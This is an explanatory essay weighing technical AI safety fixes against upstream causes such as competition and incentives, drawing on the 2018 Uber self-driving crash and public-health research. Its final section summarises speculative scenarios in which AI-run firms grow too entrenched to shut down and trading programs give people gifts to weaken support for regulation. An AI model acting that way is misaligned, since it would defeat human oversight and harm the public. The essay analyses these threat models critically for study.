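# Technical fixes and upstream causes in AI safety

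## Near and distant causes of harm from AI

AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of this work focuses on the systems themselves. Researchers train models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release and build monitors to catch misbehaviour. Other work addresses the conditions under which companies and governments build AI, such as competition between developers, market structure and liability law. Money and skilled people are limited, and some critics think the field devotes too much of both to the models. Their main reason is that a harm prevented in one way may recur in another while the conditions that led to it remain.

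A fatal crash in 2018 had causes that went back a long way, and the evidence is weaker for the more distant ones.

### The Tempe crash, traced backwards

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by experimental software from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent twenty months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest record of the crash.

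The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next four seconds the software switched between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

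Uber's engineers had designed the system to delay braking for one second whenever it detected an emergency that called for hard braking. If the permitted maximum (about 0.7 g) could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

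Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the essay that introduced the idea of structural risk from AI, wrote that the engineers held back the brakes because they feared an over-sensitive brake would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The investigators recorded no such motive. Uber told them that it was worried about false alarms, and the Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted a similar reason from their preliminary report, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for holding back Volvo's brakes: the radars shared the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands.

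So the evidence for the motive comes from journalism. In 2018 Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal emails. The employees described a unit well behind its competitors, whose leaders feared that the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close it and were planning a demonstration ride to win him over. In November 2017 a member of the product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a year-end demonstration. Two days later several engineers announced that they were turning off hard braking and hard swerving. The timing suggests a connection, but in their email the engineers gave safety as the reason, since a sudden manoeuvre could endanger inattentive drivers nearby. Matousek and Bort wrote more cautiously in a companion article, *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, that the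 wish to impress Khosrowshahi motivated the decision "in part". The evidence supports little more than that. In this account competitors influenced the decision only indirectly, through the leaders' fear of what Khosrowshahi would do, and neither the investigators nor the reporters quoted an engineer who considered competitors' cars when deciding about the brakes.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wrote that the car detected Herzberg early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. That is probably true of Volvo's brake but not of Uber's. By the time Uber's software registered an emergency, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber allowed, so the perception failure mattered a good deal.

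The evidence on weak oversight is much firmer. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. The cars had cameras pointed at their operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. In the autumn of 2017, the unit went from two operators per car to one. Efrati reported in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* that five days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller warned top executives that the software was dangerous and the backup drivers were badly trained. Arizona required companies that tested with a person in the car to follow only ordinary traffic law, and the federal government merely invited developers to submit safety reports. The investigators named the distracted operator as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the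 contributing factors.

### Terms for the links in the chain

A proximate cause is one close to the harm, such as tracking code that drops its history, an operator looking at a phone, or, in a language model, a flaw in training. An upstream cause is an earlier condition that makes many proximate causes more likely, such as competitive pressure to release early. If the employees' account is right, the same pressure to show progress led to several of Uber's shortcuts, each of which could have killed someone in a different way.

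A model-level fix is a change to an AI system or its safeguards meant to stop a particular kind of harmful behaviour. Uber made several after the crash. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for jaywalkers and braked without the one-second delay. Engineers also moved Uber's radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay enabled. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the point of impact and stopped in time, so the fixes worked as intended, at least in simulation.

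These precautions all carried a safety tax, which is what a developer gives up in money, speed or capability to make a system safer. For example, Uber told the investigators that going from two operators per car to one let it put more test cars on the road. After the crash, it brought back the second operator and cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph.

The safety portfolio is the distribution of money, people and research across ways of reducing AI risk. The NTSB's six recommendations are a small example. Five went to federal and state authorities and to the association of motor vehicle administrators. The sixth asked Uber to finish building a system for managing safety across the company. None concerned perception software, but Uber had already reworked its own by then, so the omission does not mean that the investigators thought perception unimportant. Arizona had changed much less,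 and in November 2019 any other developer could still test there just as Uber had.

"Upstream" here refers only to the conditions under which people build and release models. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, instead use it for a model's own capabilities and the controls its developer applies, and they call safety in a particular setting of use "downstream". Retraining a model, which is upstream work in their usage, counts here as a model-level fix.

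### Accident, misuse and structure

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, analysts commonly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone uses AI unethically, for example by making fake videos to disrupt politics. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that analysts who think in these terms tend to focus on the last step before the harm, and so favour remedies that act on that step: ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the culprit. They proposed adding a structural perspective, in which analysts examine the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions about AI.

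AI and its surroundings can influence each other. For example, if better data processing let one country track another's missile submarines, the threatened country might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. A war could follow even though no AI system failed and nobody misused one. Existing surroundings can also alter what people do with AI, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe placed the Uber crash in this category.

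Someone thinking about accidents imagines preventing harm by making an engineer more careful, while someone thinking about misuse imagines denying a malicious person access. The structural perspective starts from the assumption that, in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

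The comparison fits the night of March 18 rather badly, because a change in one person's behaviour could well have saved Herzberg. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. The comparison fits the test programme better, because with enough trips some operator was going to look down at the wrong moment. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Uber checked operators infrequently, but still caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB also noted that decades of research show people are very poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails.

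The choice of word also affects whom people hold responsible. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Krueger (2023) worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to take more care, when incentives will be pushing them to take less. In the discussion that followed, the safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that calling a problem "structural" can lead people to assign less blame than calling it an accident. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas a problem "in the structure" sounds like nobody's fault. Shah has a point, since Uber's managers could have hired a safety manager whatever pressure they were under.

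### Why "what share is structural?" is a poor question

In a forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author argued that structure is primarily a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. They were responding to people who had begun to treat structural risk as a third category and to ask how much of the total risk belonged in it. If every risk has a structural side, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of risk is structural. Their example was again the Uber crash, which they described as partly an accident and partly the result of bad incentives (they mistakenly wrote that a passenger had died in it). They acknowledged that some scenarios involve neither malice nor incompetence. For example, capable, well-meaning firms might hand more and more control to AI systems because any firm that refused would fall behind.

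Suppose that a harm requires both a dangerous flaw in a model, which has a 20% chance, and a release too rushed for anyone to catch the flaw, which has a 50% chance. If the two are independent, the risk of harm is 10%. Removing either the flaw or the rush would reduce that risk to zero. By that measure, each cause accounts for all of the risk, and their shares add up to 200%.

It is more useful to compare efforts by how much each would reduce the risk. Suppose a year of technical work halves the chance of a flaw, from 20% to 10%. The risk then falls from 10% to 5%. If the same money, spent on incentives, instead lowers the chance of a rushed release from 50% to 40%, the risk falls only to 8%, so the technical work reduces it more. But rushed developers probably also build worse models. If easing the rush also brought the chance of a flaw down to 10%, the risk would fall to 4%, and the incentive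 work would reduce it more. The comparison changes again if the new rules fail to change anyone's behaviour, or if new flaws replace the repaired ones.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* recommends asking roughly the same question, namely how much shaping people's incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other actions. In a later comment, its lead author was less enthusiastic even about the vocabulary, saying that harm comes from bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often from a complicated mixture of all three.

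### The upstream causes in dispute

The argument over the safety portfolio turns mostly on five upstream causes.

- Rivalry between firms can make delay expensive. Uber was trying to catch up with Google's Waymo and with GM. Whether rivalry lowers safety in general is a separate question, and a contested one.
- Rivalry between states works in a similar way, except that no authority stands above the competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who expected the country to take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".
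- Market structure covers how many developers there are and how much the leader stands to take. If AI favours very large companies, a few may dominate. If the market looks winner-take-all, coming second starts to look like losing.
- Some harms fall on third parties. Herzberg was not Uber's customer and had no say in whether it tested on that road. A company that does not pay for damage to outsiders has less reason to prevent it, and liability law is one way of sending it the bill. Uber settled a lawsuit from Herzberg's daughter and husband.
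- Incentives inside companies decide what employees get rewarded for. One former Uber engineer told Business Insider that "everything that drives bad behaviors was the bonus structure". Uber replied that only a few people had received bonuses for hitting milestones and that it had ended them. It did concede that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". One was the number of miles a car drove without human help, which gives an operator a reason not to take the wheel.

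These causes reinforce one another. A firm that trails its rivals is more likely to take risks for the sake of speed, and it has less reason to be careful if other people would suffer the harm. Within a country, the usual remedies are regulation and legal liability, which apply to every competitor at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle to using them is usually that regulators lack resources and competence.

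## Fundamental cause theory and its tests in public health

The idea that a distant cause can keep causing harm despite repeated fixes comes mainly from medical sociology. Sociologists developed it to explain why poorer people still die younger than richer people, even though medicine and sanitation have removed most of the diseases that used to kill them. Researchers have tested it for more than twenty years, with mixed results. The theory concerns the gap between groups, so it is of limited use for understanding the total amount of harm.

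### A prediction that failed

In the nineteenth century, poor people seemed to die young because they lived and worked in terrible conditions, where infectious diseases such as typhoid and tuberculosis spread easily. By the 1960s rich countries had brought most of those diseases under control, and poor people could see a doctor far more easily. In 1964 the sociologist Charles Kadushin concluded that Americans from the lower classes were no longer more likely than anyone else to become ill.

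American death rates in 2005 differed widely by education. *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Health Inequalities* (Phelan, Link and Tehranifar, 2010) reports that, among people aged 25 to 64, men with less than twelve years of education died at a rate of 821 per 100,000, compared with 249 for men with more than twelve years. The rates for women were 472 and 165. Britain's National Health Service, which offers publicly funded care to everyone, had not closed the gap there either.

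Link and Phelan (1995), in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, examined where Kadushin's reasoning had failed. He had assumed that low status led to disease through bad sanitation and missed vaccinations, and that fixing these problems would end the association between status and disease. But new links between the two had formed, including smoking. Before the 1960s there was no evidence that poorer Americans smoked more than richer ones. The difference appeared during that decade, as better-off people became less likely to start smoking and more likely to quit. They were also quicker to change their diets and take up exercise, and heart disease declined fastest among them.

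### What makes a cause fundamental

Link and Phelan's explanation is that high status brings money, knowledge, power, prestige and social connections, resources that are useful against almost any threat to health. In a cholera epidemic, people with these resources can stay away from infected areas. If the main threat is heart disease, they can eat well and find a good specialist. Some benefits come without anyone seeking them. A family that moves to a rich neighbourhood because it likes the houses also gets cleaner air, less crime and better clinics, partly because the neighbours have the influence to demand them.

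Phelan and colleagues list four features of a fundamental cause of health inequality. Such a cause affects many diseases, and it does so through many risk factors. It involves access to resources that help people avoid risks or limit the consequences of illness. Its connection with health lasts because new mechanisms replace the old ones.

That last feature depends on circumstances continuing to change and the same people repeatedly being better placed to respond. Link and Phelan wrote that the concept of a fundamental cause would not apply in a static world, with no new diseases, risks, knowledge or treatments. In such a world, each blocked mechanism would further weaken the connection, and Kadushin's prediction would eventually come true.

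Many upstream causes do not meet that standard. Link and Phelan describe how the US government cut the number of food inspectors in the 1980s and deregulated meat processing, which left consumers to protect themselves by washing their knives and cutting boards. Weak inspection is an upstream cause of infection, but if the government restored inspections, there would be no obvious reason to expect infections to return by another route.

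### The general form of the theory

Freese and Lutfey, in *Fundamental Causality*, restated the theory so that it could apply to any cause X and any outcome Y. Their version has five conditions:

- X causes Y. Low status would fail this condition if the whole correlation arose because illness makes people poor, or because some third factor produced both.
- X affects Y by very many paths. One of them runs from low income to noisy housing, from noise to high blood pressure, and from there to heart disease.
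- No single path accounts for most of the effect. If stress explained nearly all of it, researchers would do better to study stress.
- The paths mostly push in the same direction. High status can damage health too, but those effects must be much weaker than the protective ones.
- Some general process keeps producing new paths that preserve the connection. Freese and Lutfey call this process a metamechanism.

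The third condition matters for attempts to extend the theory. Phelan and Link (2015) considered whether racism is also a fundamental cause of health inequality. By Freese and Lutfey's test, racism would not qualify if racial gaps in health arose entirely through differences in socioeconomic status.

The fifth condition separates a fundamental cause from one that merely has many effects. Suppose the gap in death rates between rich and poor is a sum of contributions, G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ, with one term for each path from cause to death. A fix sets one term to zero. If no new paths appear, the gap remains after one fix, but enough fixes would bring G close to zero. If the cause is fundamental, new terms keep being added and most of them are positive. The metamechanism has to explain why most new terms are positive.

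Link and Phelan's explanation is that people want to stay healthy and those with more resources are better able to do so. Freese and Lutfey think this explains only part of the evidence. Poorer Americans, for instance, wear seat belts less often, though cars must have them and their benefits are widely known. Freese and Lutfey also object to loose wording, since saying that richer people benefit more from an innovation because they can better "harness the benefit" nearly repeats the fact to be explained. They propose three further metamechanisms: people with high status gain from the choices of those around them, have acquired different habits and tastes, and receive different treatment from institutions. These additions make the theory more realistic but harder to refute, since a researcher can choose among four processes after seeing the result.

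Women's longer lives pose a similar problem. Women generally have fewer resources than men, so a simple version of the theory predicts that they would die younger. Phelan and colleagues suggest that some men damage their health by taking risks or refusing to admit weakness in order to appear masculine. They concede that the theory becomes harder to falsify if its defenders propose such opposing mechanisms only after finding a result that doesn't fit it.

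### Preventable and unpreventable deaths

If resources protect people by helping them avoid known dangers, resources should make little difference to diseases that nobody knows how to prevent or treat. The gap in death rates between rich and poor should therefore be wide for preventable causes and narrow for the rest. Phelan, Link and colleagues (2004) tested this in *"Fundamental Causes" of Social Inequalities in Mortality* by tracking deaths among 370,930 Americans over nine years. Two physician-epidemiologists rated how preventable each cause of death was. Lung cancer and ischaemic heart disease (caused by narrowed arteries) scored high, while brain cancer and irregular heart rhythms scored low. The gaps were significantly larger for the more preventable causes.

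Mackenbach, Kulhánová and colleagues (2015), in *Variations in the relation between education and cause-specific mortality*, made the same comparison for 24 causes of death in 19 European populations. They used deaths at ages 30 to 79, mostly from the early 2000s, and calculated a relative risk for each cause in each population. A relative risk of 2 means that people with little education died at twice the rate of people with higher education. These were the medians:

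| Causes of death | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable by changes in behaviour | 2.35 | 2.30 |
| Preventable by medical care | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Preventable by measures against injury | 1.94 | 1.40 |
| All preventable causes | 2.15 | 1.90 |
| Not preventable | 1.53 | 1.43 |

The pattern fits the theory, except for injuries among women. But 1.53 is a sizeable gap for causes of death that nobody can prevent, and the use of resources does not easily explain it. Misclassification may account for some of it. Mackenbach and colleagues counted stomach cancer, which had a median relative risk of 1.95 among men, as unpreventable, though they acknowledged that deaths from it had fallen considerably in many countries.

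In *Evolution of educational inequalities in site-specific cancer mortality among Belgian men*, Vanthomme, Vandenheede and colleagues (2017) used much the same criteria and counted stomach cancer as preventable. They linked census records to 70,181 cancer deaths between 2001 and 2008 among men aged 50 to 79. Men with little education died of lung cancer at 2.23 times the rate of highly educated men. For pancreatic cancer, which neither changes in behaviour nor treatment does much to prevent, the ratio was 1.07, a difference that could be due to chance. The fit was imperfect here too, because liver cancer was counted as preventable but its ratio was only 1.10, which could also be due to chance.

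Results from Scotland were less favourable to the theory. *Socio-economic inequalities in rates of amenable mortality in Scotland* (McMinn, Seaman and colleagues, 2020) used records for about 5% of the population from 1991 to 2010, and separated amenable deaths, which timely health care could have prevented, from all others. The theory implies a wider gap for amenable deaths, but relative inequality in these deaths did not differ significantly from relative inequality in deaths overall. The study was a poor test of the theory, however, because it classed ischaemic heart disease as non-amenable, and people can often avoid heart disease through diet and exercise or by not smoking. Resources could therefore help to prevent deaths in both groups.

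### When new knowledge arrives

To see one mechanism replace another, researchers have to watch a gap form over time rather than compare causes of death at a single time. Phelan and colleagues describe several cases. In 1954, just after strong evidence emerged that smoking causes lung cancer, American polls found that belief in the link did not differ by education and that smoking rates differed little. Over the next 45 years, large differences opened up in both. The change in cholesterol was even sharper. Richer Americans once had higher levels than poorer ones, but they had lower levels after statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) came into wide use.

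Individual cases can be chosen to suit the theory, so Glied and Lleras-Muney examined a comprehensive set of diseases in two American datasets. They measured medical progress by how fast deaths from a disease fell and by how many drugs regulators had approved for it. The health gap between more and less educated people grew more for diseases with more progress. This is probably the best evidence that new mechanisms tend to favour the same people.

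Not all of these gaps last. People with more resources were at first more likely to get Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, but the United States soon distributed it widely and almost eliminated the disease, along with any inequality in who caught it. By contrast, the Pap test for cervical cancer has existed since the 1940s, and better-off women are still more likely to have one. In Belgium, relative inequality in most preventable cancers barely changed between the 1990s and the 2000s, although Vanthomme and colleagues had expected it to widen.

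Phelan and colleagues recommend distributing resources more equally and designing protections that work regardless of a person's resources. Airbags protect people who forget to buckle up, and folic acid in grain protects the babies of women who don't know to take supplements. Phelan and colleagues expect these fixes to reduce health inequalities, even though they address proximate causes and leave the fundamental cause unchanged.

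### Monks with equal living conditions

*No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks* (Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy, 2024) examines a setting in which high status brings few practical advantages. It covers 2,421 monks in Germany born between 1840 and 1959. Some were "padres", who had university degrees and often held leading positions. The others were "brothers", who usually had less education and worked as cooks, gardeners or gatekeepers. All lived in the same conditions, ate similar food and had equal access to medical care. The researchers divided the monks into six birth cohorts and found no statistically significant difference in survival from age 30 between padres and brothers in any cohort.

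A result like that does not prove that survival was equal. In the oldest cohort, padres died 6.5 years later on average than brothers, but 58 monks were too few to show whether the difference was real. The cohort born between 1900 and 1919 is more informative because it had 890 monks. Its brothers died at an average age of 75.1 and its padres at 74.1. A gap of several years would probably have shown up in a cohort that size.

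Outside the monasteries, educated people might live longer partly because they were healthier or more able to begin with. The monks are some evidence against that explanation, since padres would have brought such advantages with them. But monasteries rejected applicants with serious illnesses, which may have removed some of the difference before they entered. The result also fits any theory that attributes gaps in lifespan to unequal living conditions, so it cannot single out fundamental cause theory. The theory's most distinctive support comes from the length of the period. The main causes of death changed enormously between the first cohort and the last, yet no lasting gap opened among men who had much the same resources. Padres still ranked above brothers, but their rank did not get them better medical care.

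### When the gap appeared in Sweden

In 2010 Phelan and colleagues wrote that health inequalities had persisted at similar levels since at least the early nineteenth century. *When Did the Health Gradient Emerge?* (Bengtsson, Dribe and Helgertz, 2020) examined that claim with records from 1813 to 2015 for five parishes in southern Sweden and, from 1922, the port town of Landskrona. It compared adult death rates by occupational class and adjusted for differences such as year of birth, marital status and parish.

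A class gradient, in which mortality rises with each step down the class ladder, appeared among people aged 30 to 59 only after 1950 for women and after 1970 for men. It appeared even later among older people. In 1990–2015, across ages 30 to 89, unskilled men had 55% higher mortality than men in the top white-collar class, and unskilled women had 56% higher mortality than women in that class. In 1920–1949, class made no detectable difference outside farming, although the records for those years contain more than 4,000 deaths. The pattern was different in the earliest period, 1813–1864. Unskilled men had 63% higher mortality than men one step above them, but men at the top may also have had higher mortality than the middle classes. Too few men from the top class lived in the parishes to be sure.

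This refutes the claim of a constant gap, at least for adults in one region. It is weaker evidence against the theory itself, because resources help only when people know how to use them. Clouston, Rubin, Phelan and Link revised the theory in 2016 to include this point, proposing that each disease passes through stages. At first nobody can prevent the disease, and class matters little. Then new knowledge becomes available and the better-off use it first, so a gap opens. The gap narrows as everyone else catches up.

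The revision explains the early nineteenth century fairly well. It explains the decades before 1950 less well, when doctors understood infection and could prevent or treat much of it. Bengtsson and colleagues mention two facts that may help explain this period. Sulfa drugs, which sharply reduced deaths from pneumonia in the 1940s, were so cheap that all classes seem to have used them. And until that decade the middle and upper classes smoked more than workers did, so they spent some of their money on a habit that shortened their lives. Both facts are compatible with the theory, but it would not have led anyone to predict a gap of roughly zero.

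Sweden may also have been unusual. Other researchers found a class gap in adult mortality in parts of the Netherlands for much of the nineteenth century. Lahelma (2026), in *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world*, reports that in early seventeenth-century Geneva, life expectancy at birth was 37 years for women in the top class and 21 for women in the lowest. Those figures include deaths in childhood, unlike the Swedish ones. Lahelma thinks epidemics and other catastrophes may have kept the gap small at times by killing rich and poor alike. On this evidence the gap is very common, but its size has varied a lot and it has sometimes been absent.

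### The objection from European welfare states

If unequal resources produce unequal health, countries that share resources more equally should have smaller gaps in mortality. Mackenbach and colleagues tested this for preventable deaths, using the share of people at risk of poverty or social exclusion as a rough measure of inequality. That share was above 30% in parts of central and eastern Europe, between 20% and 30% in southern Europe, and below 20% in the Nordic countries. The mortality gaps were largest in central and eastern Europe, as predicted. But to the researchers' surprise, they were smallest in southern Europe, and the Nordic countries ranked in the middle.

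Trends within the Nordic countries raise the same difficulty. According to *Trends in educational inequalities in cause specific mortality in Norway*, the mortality gap between more and less educated middle-aged Norwegians widened from 1960 to 2000, in both absolute and relative terms. Norway had generous benefits, a largely public health system and less income inequality than most of western Europe. Sweden's class gradient likewise appeared while its welfare state was expanding.

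Defenders of the theory can reply that a welfare state equalises only some resources. Schmitz and colleagues report the argument that generous benefits reduce differences in income but leave differences in social connections and cultural background, which may then account for most of the inequality in health. This is plausible, since Freese and Lutfey note that in the United States education matters more for health than income does, and that economists have found little short-term gain in health when people's incomes rise for reasons unrelated to their health. However, Mackenbach and colleagues had no data to compare countries' inequalities in knowledge or prestige, so for now the reply is hard to test. It also weakens the case for redistributing money, the theory's most direct policy recommendation, which is much less attractive if it barely narrows the gap in health.

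Another reply is based on timing. New habits often spread first among educated people, who are therefore the first to suffer if the habit is harmful. Women in southern Europe took up smoking late, and educated women led the way. In Madrid, women with little education died of lung cancer at only 0.61 times the rate of highly educated women. As smoking spreads to less educated women, the ratio should reverse, as it has elsewhere. Timing accounts for lung cancer, but not for southern Europe's small gaps in deaths that medical care can prevent and, among men, in deaths from injuries. Mackenbach and colleagues rejected the idea that Spain and Italy simply had better welfare or health policies, and left the question open. The southern European pattern remains the most serious evidence against a simple version of the theory.

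### The gap and the level of harm

These tests all concern differences between groups, and a relative difference can grow while everyone becomes safer. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 poor people and 20 of every 1,000 rich people die in a year. Doctors then introduce a treatment that helps everyone but reaches rich people more reliably, and the rates fall to 8 and 2. The ratio between the rates has risen from 2 to 4, much as one would expect from the theory, even though deaths have fallen by 80% among the poor and 90% among the rich.

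The difference between the two rates has meanwhile shrunk from 20 per 1,000 to 6, so whether inequality has grown depends on the measure. Similarly, Vanthomme and colleagues found that in Belgium, from the 1990s to the 2000s, cancer deaths fell by 49 per 100,000 more among men with little education than among highly educated men. Their measure of relative inequality hardly changed, going from 1.88 to 1.92. The choice of measure also complicates comparisons between countries, since a country with very few deaths can have a high ratio and a small absolute gap.

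If the two groups in the example are equally large, the treatment lowers the overall death rate from 30 per 1,000 to 5. Before the treatment, lowering poor people's death rate to that of rich people would have prevented 10 of the 30 deaths, or a third. Afterwards it would prevent 3 of the remaining 5, or 60%. The upstream cause therefore accounts for a larger share of a much smaller harm. The treatment prevented 25 deaths per 1,000 and equality would now prevent 3 more, but someone who looked only at the share might conclude that the treatment had missed the real problem.

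Link and Phelan accepted in 1995 that treating proximate causes can improve the public's health, and in 2010 Phelan and colleagues called it "wrong-headed" to oppose medical advances on the grounds that they may increase inequality. The theory implies that the socioeconomic gap in health will tend to re-form, but not that overall mortality will return to its earlier level. Over the twentieth century it mostly did not. Among Swedish men aged 30 to 34, annual mortality fell from 6 per 1,000 in 1900 to less than 1 in 1997, even as a class gradient emerged. Applying the theory to competition between AI developers, where the worry is usually the total harm, therefore requires a separate argument that new mechanisms would restore that harm.

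### What lowered mortality overall

Historians and economists have argued for decades about why death rates fell. The British physician Thomas McKeown attributed most of the decline to an upstream change, rising living standards, and above all to better food, which he thought had made people more resistant to disease. He reasoned largely by elimination, noting that deaths from tuberculosis and several other infections had fallen substantially before doctors had effective drugs or vaccines against them.

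Some of the Swedish evidence supports McKeown. Bengtsson and colleagues note that before about 1865, deaths among the rural poor rose when food became expensive, which suggests that many people were close to malnutrition. That link later disappeared. But McKeown argued by eliminating alternatives, and the historian Simon Szreter objected that he had given too little weight to one of them, public health. In Szreter's account, economic growth did not automatically improve health, and fast-growing industrial towns were deadly until local governments built sewers, supplied clean water and enforced housing standards. By 1900, half of Sweden's towns had new water systems. These and new sewage treatment helped eliminate the extra mortality of city life by 1930.

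In their review *The Determinants of Mortality* (2006), Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney thought that nutrition may have mattered most in reducing mortality up to the mid-nineteenth century, public health in the decades around 1900, and medical treatment from the 1930s onwards. They tentatively named scientific knowledge and its application as the ultimate source of the decline, with income playing a smaller part than McKeown believed. Freese and Lutfey cite their work as a reason to doubt how much becoming richer, by itself, improves people's health.

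McKeown's account would make the great fall in mortality a success for upstream change, while Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney give more of the credit to technical knowledge. Szreter's evidence fits neither view neatly, because a sewer removes a proximate cause of disease and takes engineering knowledge to build, but a town council also has to raise taxes to pay for it.

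## The case for working on upstream causes

Several writers on catastrophic risk come close to arguing that competition between AI developers would bring harm back after a technical fix removed it, though none uses fundamental cause theory.

### Processes that do not depend on who acts

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) coined the term RAAP for a process that reaches the same result even if it is disturbed, no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front tends to choose the route, and people can swap places without changing the destination. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade that person alone. Critch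 thinks the same may be true of AI. Shutting down one company, or aligning one system (making it act as people intend), might not avert a catastrophe, and might even be harder than changing the conditions that all companies and systems face.

His main illustration is a story called the Production Web. Technology companies start selling software that does managers' work. Firms that use it make faster decisions, and firms that don't fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated firms begin trading mainly with one another, and eventually they can run without any input from outside. Each of them roughly maximises production, although the goals its software has learned are opaque. People receive so many cheap goods that nobody can make a good legal case against the firms. By the time everyone agrees that the firms are acting against humanity's long-term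 interests, their facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die out.

Critch then changes who does what, but every variant ends in extinction. In one variant, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries relax their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. In a much faster variant, which takes about two years, autonomous trading programs build free houses for the public and give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation.

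The common ending comes from competitive pressure, which Critch describes as a control loop. A thermostat works this way: if someone opens a window, the heating runs until the room is warm again. In the Production Web, a firm that slows down to keep people in charge loses business to firms that don't, so the economy returns to its course. Anyone who has identified the loop can predict that machines will replace people without knowing whether managers or engineers will go first. The best argument for upstream work is probably that easing the pressure could also prevent failures nobody has thought of, whereas a model-level fix usually requires someone to foresee a particular failure.

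Critch thinks work on models should continue alongside work on upstream causes. One can describe the catastrophe as the combined behaviour of many agents or as the effect of competitive pressure, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. The first description suggests giving every agent strong preferences against human extinction, and the second suggests reducing the pressure to a tolerable level. "Both types of interventions are valuable, complementary, and arguably necessary," he writes, though he concedes that nobody has worked out what level would be tolerable. His fairly narrow complaint about the safety portfolio is that too few of the people who study existential risk from AI in technical terms also study group processes that way.

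The argument is weak because its stories are invented. They show that many sequences of events could have the same ending, but Critch chose the sequences, and in none of them do the major economies agree on rules and enforce them. His argument requires governments to fall behind eventually, but he gives no general reason why they must. The AI in every variant is also faulty, because it has learned goals that nobody chose. If it did what directors and shareholders wanted, some of them would presumably object as the oxygen ran out. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made roughly this point in reply.

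### Slow routes to catastrophe

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control in which no AI system has to turn against its users. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human labour and thought. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes, for instance, has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. As AI takes over the work, that reason weakens, and so does people's influence as voters and customers. Losses in one area then spread to others, because economic power shapes politics and culture.

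Competition makes this hard to stop, since companies and countries that insist on keeping people in charge lose ground to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues also consider what would happen after a remedy was applied, which brings them closer than Critch to fundamental cause theory. Using one institution to restrain another may only move the problem. If a state taxes automated companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on the state continuing to care about them. Rules that limit the use of AI would reward anyone who got around them. Kulveit and colleagues call for both technical research and new forms of governance, but they offer no concrete plan for how either would stop the decline.

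In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) also focuses on slow change. She argues that smaller harms could accumulate and weaken society until a shock causes a permanent collapse. Most writing on existential risk imagines one decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In her scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and countries that can no longer cooperate drift into war.

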